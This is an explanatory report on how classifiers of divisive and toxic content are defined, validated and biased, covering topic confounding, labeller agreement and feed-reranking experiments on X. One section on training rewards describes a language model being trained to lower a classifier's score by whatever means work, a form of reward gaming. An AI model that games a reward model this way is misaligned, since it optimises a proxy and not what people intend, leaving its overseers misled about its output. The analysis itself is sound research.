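# How classifiers of divisive content fail under optimisation pressure

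## What is a classifier of divisive content, and what is it used for?

A classifier of divisive content is a program that estimates how far a text, usually a social media post or comment, sets social or political groups against each other. The groups may be parties, religions or ethnic groups, or looser groups such as urban and rural residents. Researchers use the estimates to measure hostility between groups online, and a few teams have used them to reorder people's feeds. An AI developer could also use them as a training signal for a system that writes text.

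Classifiers of divisive content are new, and *Detecting Divisive Language* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its own as one of the first. Classifiers of rudeness, abuse and hate speech are much older, and most of what researchers know about how such classifiers fail comes from them.

### How a text becomes a flag

Developers build these classifiers in two main ways. They can collect texts, ask people to label each one as divisive or not, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels. Or they can give a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, a written definition and ask it whether a text fits. He and colleagues combined the two. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label 10,000 YouTube comments about the 2024 US presidential election using their definition. A smaller model learned from 9,000 of those labels, then labelled another 990,000 comments. A third model, small enough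 to run cheaply on millions of posts, learned from this larger set.

What comes out is a score, often a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. Take an invented post:

> The new water tax robs farmers to fill swimming pools in the city. City people have never done an honest day's work, so of course they voted for it.

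The second sentence sets one group against another, so a good classifier should flag the post. If the post scores 0.7, the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but misses it at a threshold of 0.8. That miss is a false negative, a text that has the property but isn't flagged. Without the second sentence, the post is only a complaint about who pays a tax, which is common in a democracy. If the classifier still gives it 0.6, perhaps because "robs", "farmers" and "city" often appear in angry posts, a threshold of 0.5 produces a false positive, a flag on a text that lacks the property.

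Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but brings back the false negative. A threshold of 0.65 classifies both versions correctly, but over thousands of posts the scores of divisive and harmless texts overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly.

The yes-or-no answer also hides the classifier's uncertainty. GPT-5.2 could label a comment "potentially divisive", but for the later models He and colleagues removed that middle category, leaving only yes and no.

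### Three definitions in use

"Divisive" has no agreed technical meaning, and the definition a team picks settles what counts as an error in the first place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, work with eight factors that they call antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, or AAPA:

1. partisan animosity: dislike of the other party's supporters
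2. support for undemocratic practices: readiness to give up democratic principles if one's own party gains
3. support for partisan violence: readiness to use violence against the other side's supporters
4. support for undemocratic candidates: readiness to ignore democratic practices so that one's own candidates win
5. opposition to bipartisan cooperation: resistance to working with the other party
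6. social distrust: distrust of people in general
7. social distance: reluctance to have personal contact with the other side's supporters
8. biased evaluation of politicised facts: scepticism toward facts that suit the other party's worldview

A language model checks each political post for each of the eight factors. The post's score is the number of factors the model finds, and a post that scores at least four counts as AAPA. A separate classifier filters out non-political posts beforehand, using a broad definition of "political" that includes social issues, news and current events.

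The factors come from an earlier study that tested ways of changing people's attitudes, and they don't fit posts exactly. To detect the eighth factor, biased evaluation of facts, the model has to determine what is a fact and which party it favours. In the participants' feeds, partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear together, and these four are enough to reach the threshold. A post can therefore reach it without opposing democracy. An invented example is "I can't stand Blue voters, I wouldn't have one in the house, their crime figures are made up and you can't trust anybody these days", assuming the crime figures are in fact accurate.

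He and colleagues define divisive language differently, as language that explains political or social disagreement by group identity rather than by interests, arguments or circumstances. They check whether a text mentions identifiable social groups and whether it attributes outcomes, often bad ones, to what those groups are. The water-tax post fits this definition exactly, because it explains city people's votes for the tax by the sort of people they supposedly are. The same post should score close to zero on the AAPA scale, because most of the scale's factors concern parties and their supporters, and "city people" are not a party. Arguably, the post about Blue voters would score high on the AAPA scale because it is full of dislike, but would not fit He and colleagues' definition because it never explains a disagreement by what Blue voters are.

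The widest of the three definitions comes from *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 110,000 labelled texts in 22 languages. It defines polarisation as opinions, beliefs or behaviour growing more extreme in a way that sharpens division and conflict between groups. Read literally, this describes a process over time, which a single post cannot show. In practice, the labellers decide whether a text is polarised and then mark its type: political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or "other", which covers matters such as economic class. They also mark which of six rhetorical means it uses: stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, extreme or absolute language, lack of empathy, and invalidation (denying a group's identity or existence). Both invented posts would probably count as polarised.

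This definition is already widely used. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which more than 1,000 participants built classifiers to reproduce the labels in the POLAR data.

So a finding of "little divisive content" can mean quite different things, depending on the classifier's definition. A feed full of contempt between religions could score low on the AAPA scale yet be badly polarised by POLAR's standard. How well labellers agree when using these definitions, and how accurately the classifiers apply them, are separate questions.

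### Toxicity, hate speech and the older evidence

A toxicity classifier scores a text for rudeness or abuse, whoever the target is. Hate speech is a narrower category because it attacks people for belonging to a group, typically one marked by race, religion or sexuality. Toxicity and hate speech both overlap with divisive content, and many researchers have used them as stand-ins for it. He et al. object that abuse often targets an individual, and calling a neighbour a moron doesn't divide one group from another. They also object that a text can divide groups politely or as a joke.

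POLAR contains a good example of polite divisive content, a sentence in which the speaker mentions a tan from Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to wait in line at the hospital. The sentence contains no insult, swear word or named group, but all three labellers marked it as polarised with high confidence because they read it as a remark about the privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy.

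The two kinds of classifier are still closely related, so faults in the older toxicity classifiers can easily carry over to the newer ones. The best-known toxicity classifier is the Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw recently extended it from toxicity to more than a dozen other qualities of a text, including compassion, moral outrage and alienation (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). The data overlap too. For Chinese, Turkish, Polish, Burmese and Italian, Naseem and colleagues relabelled texts from existing collections of toxic or hateful speech. When they trained six small language models to detect polarisation, a hate-speech model did best in English.

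Not every fault of toxicity classifiers will carry over to classifiers of divisive content, and some may get worse. Errors caused by swear words should matter less under a definition that ignores swearing, but errors caused by the mere mention of a group could matter more, since the presence of a social group is the first of He and colleagues' two signals. A classifier that relied on that signal alone would flag almost any post about farmers and city people. A large language model that works from a written definition may also make different mistakes from a network trained on thousands of labels that people assigned in a hurry. Evidence on toxicity classifiers is a good reason to suspect a fault in a classifier of divisive content, but confirming it requires a test on divisive content.

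### Audit, feed ranking and training reward

How much harm a false positive does depends on how the score is used. In an audit, researchers use it to examine a system without changing anything. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports the kind of result an audit is meant to produce. It compared tweets chosen by an engagement-based ranking, which favours what people are likely to click, like or share, with tweets in reverse-chronological order. The ranking amplified tweets that expressed animosity toward the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations, a modest but clear shift. A classifier lets researchers run such comparisons over millions of posts. He et al. intend their classifier for this kind of research and diagnosis, and explicitly not for enforcement or content moderation. Errors still distort an audit, but nobody's audience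 depends on the score, so people have little reason to write with the classifier in mind.

In feed ranking, a platform, or a program in the reader's browser, moves posts up or down according to the classifier's score. One algorithm that Stray and colleagues tested averages a post's scores for "bridging" qualities, such as curiosity and reasoning, then subtracts the average of its scores for negative ones, such as insult and identity attack. The higher the result, the higher the post ranks. The algorithm can only rank what people have already written. But if a platform adopted it for everyone, writers who depend on reaching a large audience would have a reason to find out what the classifier penalises.

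The pressure is strongest when developers turn the score into a training reward, a number that training adjusts an AI system to increase. A language model repeatedly writes texts, the classifier scores them, and training changes the model slightly each time to make texts with better scores more likely. The classifier serves as the reward model, the component that supplies the reward, which developers usually train on human preferences. Training can use the raw score, so there is often no longer a threshold, and a drop from 0.31 to 0.29 counts as progress whether or not any reader would notice a difference. A human writer has to guess what lowers the score, whereas training tests many texts and reinforces whatever lowers it. Unless developers add another check, training optimises for the score alone.

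In each of these uses, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Optimisation pressure is the strength of the push to get a better score. It is weakest in auditing, stronger in ranking and strongest in training.

### The ten-day experiment on X

The best case for these classifiers comes from feed ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published a field experiment in *Science* in November 2025, titled *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. It tested whether AAPA posts cause affective polarisation, which is dislike of people because they support the opposing political side. The experiment ran without X's participation, using a browser extension that 1,256 American users installed to intercept their X feed and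 reorder it before it reached the screen.

Piccardi and colleagues described the procedure in a 2024 preprint, their first report of the experiment. Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension sent a batch of about 35 posts to the researchers' server. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, checked those for the eight factors. The feed stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved AAPA posts down for a random half of the 727 people in one experiment, and added AAPA posts near the top for a random half of the 529 people in another. The rest kept their normal feed as a control.

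The team removed no posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they wanted to be cautious because of possible censorship concerns. But moving a post far enough down the feed can have nearly the same effect as removing it. The penalty for a post was its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of five moved down 150 places. Half the participants saw fewer than about 94 posts a day. Exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91 per cent.

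Participants rated their feelings toward the other party before and after the experiment on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer AAPA posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The *Science* version reports both shifts as more than two degrees, finds that the effect did not differ by party, and compares its size to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. Anger and sadness also changed by roughly four to five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but these changes did not appear in the surveys afterwards.

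The two-degree effect is small and uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with one twice as large. The result is persuasive because the second experiment increased exposure instead of reducing it and found the opposite change. The two experiments changed exposure by very different amounts, since the added posts raised it by only 23 per cent. The extension chose those posts from the 100 highest-scoring ones available, which may be why so few of them had such a large effect.

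Earlier experiments give the finding more weight. Researchers working with Meta had tried chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources on Facebook and Instagram, and none of these changed polarisation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi concludes that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This counts in favour of classifiers, because only they can identify animosity quickly enough to target it in a feed.

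The experiment leaves a gap in that argument. The control groups kept their feeds unchanged, and no group had an equal number of calm political posts pushed down. People in the first experiment therefore saw less politics near the top of their feed as well as less hostility. An exploratory analysis in the preprint helps a little. Participants whose feeds held a larger share of posts with partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of facts ended up colder toward the other party. But this is a correlation, so it cannot show that hostility as the classifier defines it caused the effect.

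The study was also limited to partisans who used X in a desktop browser during an election campaign and whose feeds were at least five per cent about politics or social issues. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello notes in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effect might fade or build up over time.

Accounts differ on what happened to engagement, the clicks, likes and time that platforms sell to advertisers. The preprint reports no significant change. Participants with fewer AAPA posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news article on the *Science* version, says these participants spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. It also wrongly describes the extension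 as removing posts, so its account calls for some caution. Still, likes were lower in both accounts, so a small loss of engagement is a reasonable guess. The public data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) include time spent, likes and reposts, so outsiders can check.

A larger, longer trial found a similar but weaker effect. Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people to one of five ranking algorithms or to an unchanged feed. The trial ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the same election. Taken together, the algorithms lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees. Time on the platform fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

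Only two of the five algorithms had a statistically significant effect on their own. One was the Perspective-based ranking, which subtracts scores for insults and outrage from scores for bridging qualities and had an effect of 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news articles from reliable outlets that matched the user's interests and had an effect of 0.044. The trial was too small to tell the algorithms apart, but scoring posts for hostility had no visible advantage over adding reliable news.

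The people who wrote the posts could not react to either experiment. The extensions ran in readers' browsers and the platforms' own ranking did not change, so a post that dropped 150 places for one participant kept its place for everybody else. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the team behind the larger trial, gives this as a reason to expect bigger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists and politicians might change what they write to rank well. Whether polarisation would then fall depends on what they change. A politician could lower the classifier's score by no longer sneering at the other side's voters, which would also reduce hostility, or by sneering in wording that the classifier misses, which would not. An experiment on existing posts cannot detect the second response.

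## Do these classifiers detect divisiveness or political topic?

Most of these classifiers probably detect both, and developers' published scores rarely show in what proportion. Arguments about politics are more often hostile than arguments about gardening, so a classifier can do well on a test largely by recognising politics. A more basic question is whether the labels are reliable, because developers use them both to train a classifier and to test it. If people can't agree on which texts are divisive, a good test score is weak evidence that a classifier detects divisiveness.

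### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each call half of a set of posts divisive. They would agree on about 50 per cent if they labelled the posts by tossing coins. If they agree on 70 per cent, that is 20 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.4.

Annotator agreement on the English texts in POLAR is almost exactly at that level, 0.39. Across the 22 languages, Naseem and colleagues report figures from 0.83 for Khmer and 0.79 for Nepali down to 0.25 for Arabic and 0.13 for Burmese. German has the lowest, 0.10, but on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance-level agreement. The choice of measure can make a large difference, as with Urdu, which gets 0.29 on one version of kappa and 0.70 on another.

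All the labellers worked from the same guidelines, translated and adapted for each language. Naseem and colleagues attribute the low agreement to sarcasm, hidden meanings and local politics, and argue that disagreement can reveal real ambiguity in a text rather than carelessness. They may well be right, but this doesn't help a developer who needs one label per text. When agreement is as low as in German or Burmese, a classifier may be learning the habits of whoever labelled each post.

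High agreement among the people labelling texts doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In most languages, the best entries in the POLAR competition often had an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.) Scores were much lower in Burmese, Italian, German and Khmer, even though people agreed most in Khmer. Naseem and colleagues suspect that the models lack information about local contexts.

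### What the flagged posts have in common

Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, looked at what a broad flag for hostility actually collects. The material was 25 million tweets from seven influence campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 40,464 preselected pairs of a tweet and a possible target for hostility or divisiveness toward an outside group. It did so under two prompts, one loose and one strict, and a pair counted only if the model flagged it under both. That left 5,457 flagged posts, which Ferrara sorted with a fixed rule according to whom or what they attacked:

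| What the post attacks | Share of flagged posts |
|---|---|
| people, for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or similar | 50.1% |
| parties, ideologies or politicians | 30.4% |
| states and their foreign policy | 19.5% |

Only 18.7 per cent of the flagged posts both attacked people for their identity and dehumanised them or called for their exclusion or harm. Ferrara criticises researchers who report such flags as a rate of hate speech, which here would overstate the rate about twofold. Researchers measuring divisive content face a slightly different problem, since most definitions of it include partisan attacks. Invective against a foreign government, which makes up a fifth of the flags, is harder to classify because it needn't set any social groups against each other.

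The mixture also varies between campaigns. In one of the two campaigns attributed to Venezuela, 94 per cent of the flagged posts were partisan attacks. Both Iranian campaigns mostly attacked states, and both Russian ones mostly attacked people for their identity. Comparing only the rates of flagged posts would not show these differences.

Ferrara's sorting is uncertain. On 110 posts, agreement between the rule and an expert had a kappa of 0.52. A second expert relabelled 80 of the more contestable ones, and agreement between the two experts was only 0.44. The share of identity attacks ranges from 45 to 67 per cent, depending on where the rule's boundary is set.

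The more basic decision is whether to flag a post at all. On a random sample of 100 tweets, the original model's flags agreed with human labels at 0.82. Ferrara then assembled 102 posts, many of them borderline, and had three experts label each one. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50, and all three agreed on 63 per cent of the posts. The model's agreement with the experts' majority was 0.44.

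Of nineteen language models given the same task, the best scored 0.60 against the experts' majority, which is higher than the agreement between any two experts. Larger and newer models had no clear advantage. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newest, flagged only about a fifth of the posts that the majority flagged. Which model did best also depended on the expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the first expert at 0.71 but with the second at only 0.36, apparently because the model and the first expert both flagged few posts. A developer who hires one expert to label the training data therefore builds that expert's threshold for hostility into the classifier.

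Ferrara warns against reading the fall from 0.82 to 0.44 as one instrument getting worse, because the two samples had different labellers as well as different posts. Still, the contrast fits the general rule that a test with many easy cases produces a high score. The easiest cases for a classifier of divisive content are posts unrelated to politics.

### A rule that detects only politics

Topic confounding means scoring a text as divisive because of its subject, since subject and hostility occur together in the data. An invented example shows how well a classifier can do this way. Take 1,000 posts, of which 320 are political:

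| | Divisive | Not divisive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 100 | 220 | 320 |
| Other | 5 | 675 | 680 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

A rule that flags every political post and no others, regardless of hostility, catches 100 of the 105 divisive posts (95 per cent).

Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the divisive post is political and the harmless one isn't, which happens in 100/105 × 675/895, or about 72 per cent, of pairs. Another 27 per cent of pairs tie because both posts are political or neither is, and counting these as half adds 13.5 percentage points. The AUC is therefore about 0.85, which many developers would consider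 good enough to publish.

However, the rule gives all 320 political posts the same score, so its AUC among them is 0.5 and it cannot distinguish the divisive ones from the harmless ones. Its 220 false positives are all political posts that set nobody against anybody, and they make up more than two thirds of the posts it flags.

If a classifier ranked all political posts above all others, and every divisive political post above every harmless one, its overall AUC would be 0.97. The AUC would only fall to 0.85 if it ordered the political posts at random. A published AUC of 0.88 could therefore come from a classifier that is barely better than guessing at which political posts are divisive.

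Accuracy, the share of posts that a classifier labels correctly, is even less informative here. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 895 of the 1,000 posts correctly.

Testing only on political posts shows whether a classifier is simply labelling political posts as divisive. The X experiment filtered out non-political posts, which was a useful safeguard of this kind. But the same problem can occur among political topics. If posts about abortion are more often divisive than posts about road repairs, a classifier can score well on political posts by recognising the topic of abortion.

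### How the confound gets into the data

Training favours any feature of a text that helps to predict the label. In the invented data, 31 per cent of political posts are divisive, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of other posts, so a classifier can use topic to predict divisiveness, and nothing in ordinary training discourages this. The fault is easy to overlook because the correlation is real.

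The way researchers collect texts can strengthen the link between topic and label. Abuse and divisive content are rare in a random sample, so researchers often search for topics or keywords where they expect to find them. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) calls this focused sampling. It reports that classification scores on popular datasets of abusive language were much lower than published scores under realistic conditions that reduced dataset bias, and that this bias was most noticeable in datasets built by focused sampling. Datasets with a larger share of implicit abuse were affected more, probably because a classifier relies more on topic when a text contains no slurs or insults. If so, classifiers of divisive content may have the same problem, since divisive content is often polite.

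In a well-known dataset of tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected in 2016, "#mkr", the hashtag of an Australian television cooking contest, was among the most common words in the sexist tweets. A classifier trained on those tweets could easily treat mentions of the programme as evidence of sexism.

Harmless training examples can also teach a classifier to rely on topic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that those in Wikipedia Detox, a dataset used to train classifiers of abusive language, leaned toward topics peculiar to Wikipedia. A classifier can then learn that talk about Wikipedia is harmless, which doesn't help it classify text from elsewhere. Removing those topics improved performance on other datasets. These three findings concern abuse, toxicity and hate speech, but the mechanism isn't specific to them.

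Labelling can add to the confound, even when the labellers are careful. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes the forerunner of the classifier in the X experiment. Its coding scheme rated political posts from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong) on each of the eight AAPA factors. On partisan animosity, a post got a 2 for either partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration", and a 3 for both. A post that showed no support for undemocratic practices still qualified for a 2 on that factor if it contained name-calling, emotion or exaggeration.

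Under a literal reading of this scheme, one heated sentence about farm subsidies raises the ratings for both factors. People write more heatedly about some subjects than others, so the subject affects the score through the emotion. None of the scheme's three ratings for undemocratic practices fits a calm proposal to ignore an election result, because a 3 also requires name-calling and emotion.

### Tests on political text alone

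The most direct way to reduce the confound is to take every text, divisive or not, from the same subject area. He and colleagues used only comments on election videos, from the five weeks before the vote. They drew from a pool of 8.3 million and favoured comments with many replies, on the theory that these either provoke a fight or start a conversation. A model trained on these comments gains little from detecting that a text is about politics.

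They tested each version of their classifier on 400 comments that people had labelled, with an expert settling disagreements. The larger model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the small one was RoBERTa:

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | the written definition only | 0.535 |
| Llama | 9,000 labels from GPT-5.2 | 0.765 |
| Llama | the same labels with GPT-5.2's written reasons | 0.827 |
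| RoBERTa | 9,000 labels from GPT-5.2 | 0.625 |
| RoBERTa | 990,000 labels from the trained Llama | 0.827 |

The first row suggests that a written definition isn't enough, at least for a small model. Given a definition of divisive language, Llama was right only slightly more than half the time. Training on written reasons improved accuracy, and so did a much larger set of labels. The small model became as accurate as the larger one that had labelled its data, which is plausible because random mistakes in 990,000 labels tend to cancel out. Systematic mistakes would remain, so if GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on some subject or group, both later models probably do too.

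An accuracy of 0.827 within a single political subject is decent evidence that the classifier detects more than political topic, but it is hard to say how much more. With 400 comments, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and He and colleagues ran each version only once. They report only accuracy and leave the balance between missed cases and false positives for later work.

The published examples suggest that a classifier might use a narrower shortcut, flagging any comment that mentions a religious or ethnic group. This rule would label all six examples correctly. The three divisive comments all mention such a group, including one that begins "No real Christian would vote for Harris". The three non-divisive comments don't, though one says that a judge should be removed and another asks why people are angry. Six examples can't show how the rule would do on the other 394 test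 comments, but identity terms are a well-known source of false positives, and using only election videos doesn't remove them.

Jia and colleagues also used only political material. They collected 10,000 posts from political pages on Facebook in January 2023 and selected 405 with widely varying levels of engagement. Two members of the team rated all 405 posts on the eight factors, and their total scores agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895. This agreement was far higher than among POLAR's English labellers, probably because the two raters had a detailed scheme and worked closely together. It isn't evidence that strangers would rate the posts the same way.

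GPT-4 then rated the posts using prompts based on the same scheme. The team refined the prompts on 205 posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores ranked the test posts in much the same order as the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be an identical order. Since every post was political, GPT-4 could not have achieved this just by recognising politics. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can grade hostility within politics, although the total scores may still reflect emotion and narrower topics.

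GPT-4's performance looks weaker on the eight factors taken individually. On average, it gave the same rating as the human raters 81.5 per cent of the time. But the human raters gave a 1, the lowest rating, 79.2 per cent of the time, so a program that always answered "1" would have done almost as well. The average F1 score, which is harder to inflate in this way, was 0.58. It was 0.87 for support for partisan violence and 0.71 for partisan animosity, but only 0.50 for support for undemocratic candidates and 0.30 for support for undemocratic practices.

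These last two factors were extremely rare, and the human raters gave 99 per cent of the test posts a 1 on each. On undemocratic practices, GPT-4 matched the human ratings for only 72.5 per cent of posts, so it must have given a higher rating to at least a quarter of the posts in which people found nothing. A likely explanation is that GPT-4 followed the coding scheme's instruction to give heated posts a 2, while the human raters used their common sense.

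Jia and colleagues argue that the errors hardly affected the ranking of posts, because the human totals barely depended on the two rare factors. That is a reasonable defence for a feed ranking. But an auditor who used the same model to count the posts that oppose democracy would get a badly inflated number.

The team also tested whether ranking a feed by GPT-4's scores affected readers in the same way as ranking it by human scores. In an experiment with 558 American partisans, moving high-scoring posts down the feed reduced animosity toward the other party by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a feed ranked by engagement. The reduction was about the same with human and GPT-4 scores. An earlier experiment with 1,380 people weakens this as evidence about the classifier. In that experiment, a chronological feed lowered animosity about as much as the feed ranked by human scores,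 so a ranking can match the effect of those scores without measuring hostility.

None of these validations is a topic-matched test, which would compare hostile and non-hostile texts on the same subject. Ferrara comes fairly close in a check on tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for its interference in the 2016 US election. Other researchers had already sorted the agency's accounts by role. Whatever the account's role, Ferrara's model examined only tweets that contained hostile-sounding cues and a possible target. It flagged between 5.4 and 16.7 per cent of these tweets for the four kinds of troll account, but 1.1 per cent for accounts that passed on news. A model that reacted only to mentions of groups and conflict would presumably have flagged far more of the news tweets. However, the trolls and the news accounts may have covered different stories, so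 topic could still explain the difference.

### Are political subjects hostile in themselves?

A defender of topic-driven scores might say they need little correction. If nearly everything people write about abortion or gun control is hostile, flagging the topic is a crude but sensible way to flag hostility.

Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, tested part of this question on 1.4 million Reddit posts. They trained one model to predict how controversial a post is and another to predict how toxic its replies will be on average, using only the text of the post. Posts in political forums were more controversial than others (median score 0.39 against 0.20) and drew more toxic replies (0.22 against 0.09). Political topic is therefore fairly strongly associated with both measures, and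 a classifier can exploit that association.

Within a subject, however, the predictions varied widely. A post about gun control that called its opponents scum ranked in the 95th percentile for toxic replies, while one that asked how gun laws could satisfy both parties ranked in the 30th. Both gun posts were in the top two per cent for controversy. A post on abortion that argued for a limit at 15 weeks ranked in the 39th percentile for toxic replies, while one that made an accusation against Kamala Harris on the same subject ranked in the 99th. The 15-week post matters most for classifiers because it takes a definite position on a bitter dispute without attacking anyone.

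Seckin and colleagues picked these pairs for their contrast, so they don't show how common calm posts are. The percentiles are also a model's predictions, and the model may rely on shortcuts. Posts with more questions had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.44 among controversial posts, but a question mark doesn't make a text friendly. The study also measures the hostility of replies, which can differ from the hostility of the post. For example, a polite post can draw furious replies, and a post that sneers at the other side may get only praise from its own.

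For the frequency of hostility by subject, Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, have better data. They ran a toxicity classifier over 89.6 million tweets that 43,151 politically engaged American users posted in 2022, and then grouped the tweets by topic. These are some of the topics with the most toxic tweets:

| Topic | Tweets | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
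| War in Ukraine | 763,153 | 4.8% |
| Abortion | 309,723 | 6.0% |
| Stolen or rigged elections | 295,356 | 7.6% |
| Joe Biden and his administration | 246,868 | 15.8% |
| The Democratic and Republican parties | 111,763 | 20.3% |

About 6 per cent of all tweets in the collection were toxic. Tweets about abortion were no more toxic than average in the year the Supreme Court ended the federal right to it, and tweets about the war were less toxic. Tweets about a politician or party were more often toxic, which makes sense because there is someone to insult. But more than four in five tweets about Biden were still not toxic, so a rule that flagged tweets by subject would be wrong far more often than right.

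Hanley and Durumeric found almost no correlation (0.05) between users' position on the left–right scale and how toxic they were. Toxicity correlated more strongly (0.32) with how widely the accounts a user mentioned ranged across the political spectrum. People who dealt with both sides tended to be more toxic than people who kept to their own. All the account characteristics together explained only about a fifth of the variation in toxicity between users. Although these are only correlations, they suggest that hostility depends more on whom people are talking to than on what they believe or which issue they discuss.

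These figures show only that political subjects aren't always rude, not that they aren't always divisive. A tweet saying that the other party stole an election may be polite and still score high on the AAPA factors. Both studies also used an automatic toxicity classifier to decide what was hostile, and such classifiers also have problems with political content.

### Toxicity scores on political speech

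*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared Jigsaw's Perspective API with human judgement on three American news programmes. Two people rated the tone of 219 transcript snippets of about 200 words from February 2019, many chosen because they were notably civil or uncivil. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least civil, Fox's *Hannity* averaged 7.1, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* 5.0 and *PBS NewsHour* 3.9. Perspective's average toxicity scores were 0.33, 0.15 and 0.17 respectively, so it rated *PBS NewsHour*, which people found the most civil, as slightly more toxic than *The Rachel Maddow Show*. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.51 for snippets and 0.29 for whole transcripts.

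Sarcasm caused some of the errors. In one MSNBC snippet, the host mocked the president for suggesting Fourth of July fireworks as though the tradition were new. People rated the snippet 7.6 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.10. Perspective gave much higher scores to the name-calling on Fox, which resembles what people write in online comments.

The other part was vocabulary. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes, one at a time, into five plain sentences such as "We wrote WORD on the page." None of these sentences is rude, whatever the word. Some inoffensive words still pushed at least one sentence past 0.5, including "killed", "shooting", "hypocrisy" and several names of social groups. Another 325 stayed below 0.5 but scored clearly higher than ordinary words. These included "abortion", "gun", "police", "governor", "voters", "Democrats" and "Republicans".

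This is almost pure topic confounding, since the classifier has nothing in the sentences to react to except the word. The increases from the 325 words could be small. Common words averaged 0.09, and a word made the list if its average was more than two standard deviations above that, or about 0.11. A moderator using a threshold of 0.5 would not notice increases that small, but they would show up in scores averaged over a month of programmes, because political news uses these words constantly. The tests used a version of Perspective that is now at least five years old, so particular words may score differently today.

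Conference notes on snurb.info describe similar evidence from a project on tweets about immigration in the United States and Britain. Students hand-coded more than 40,000 tweets, and automatic classifiers gave their highest toxicity scores to profanity and insults rather than to subtler forms of toxicity such as discrimination or character assassination. Toxicity scores can therefore be too high for ordinary political words and too low for hostility in polite language.

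One response is to write the distinction into the definition. Motte studied every tweet by members of the US Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, using Perspective's score alongside a language model with a custom definition of political incivility that explicitly excludes respectful criticism. This should help with calm but critical posts if the model applies the exclusion as intended. GPT-4's ratings for undemocratic practices are a reason to check by hand whether it does.

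## Why do they flag minority dialects and mentions of identity?

Classifiers flag minority dialects and mentions of identity mainly because of two faults in their training data. Sampling bias arises because people often name a group when they attack it, so a classifier learns to treat the name itself as a sign of hostility. Annotation bias arises because labellers misread a dialect they don't speak, and the classifier learns their mistakes. Nearly all the evidence concerns classifiers of toxicity and hate speech, though developers collect and label the data for classifiers of divisive content in similar ways.

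### How a harmless word becomes evidence

Sampling bias doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. Take 1,000 invented comments, of which 100 are hostile. The name of a group appears in 10 per cent of the hostile comments and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 10 hostile and 18 harmless comments with the name. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment is hostile if it contains the name:

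P(hostile | name) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.36

So the name raises the estimate from 10 to 36 per cent, even though most comments that contain it are harmless.

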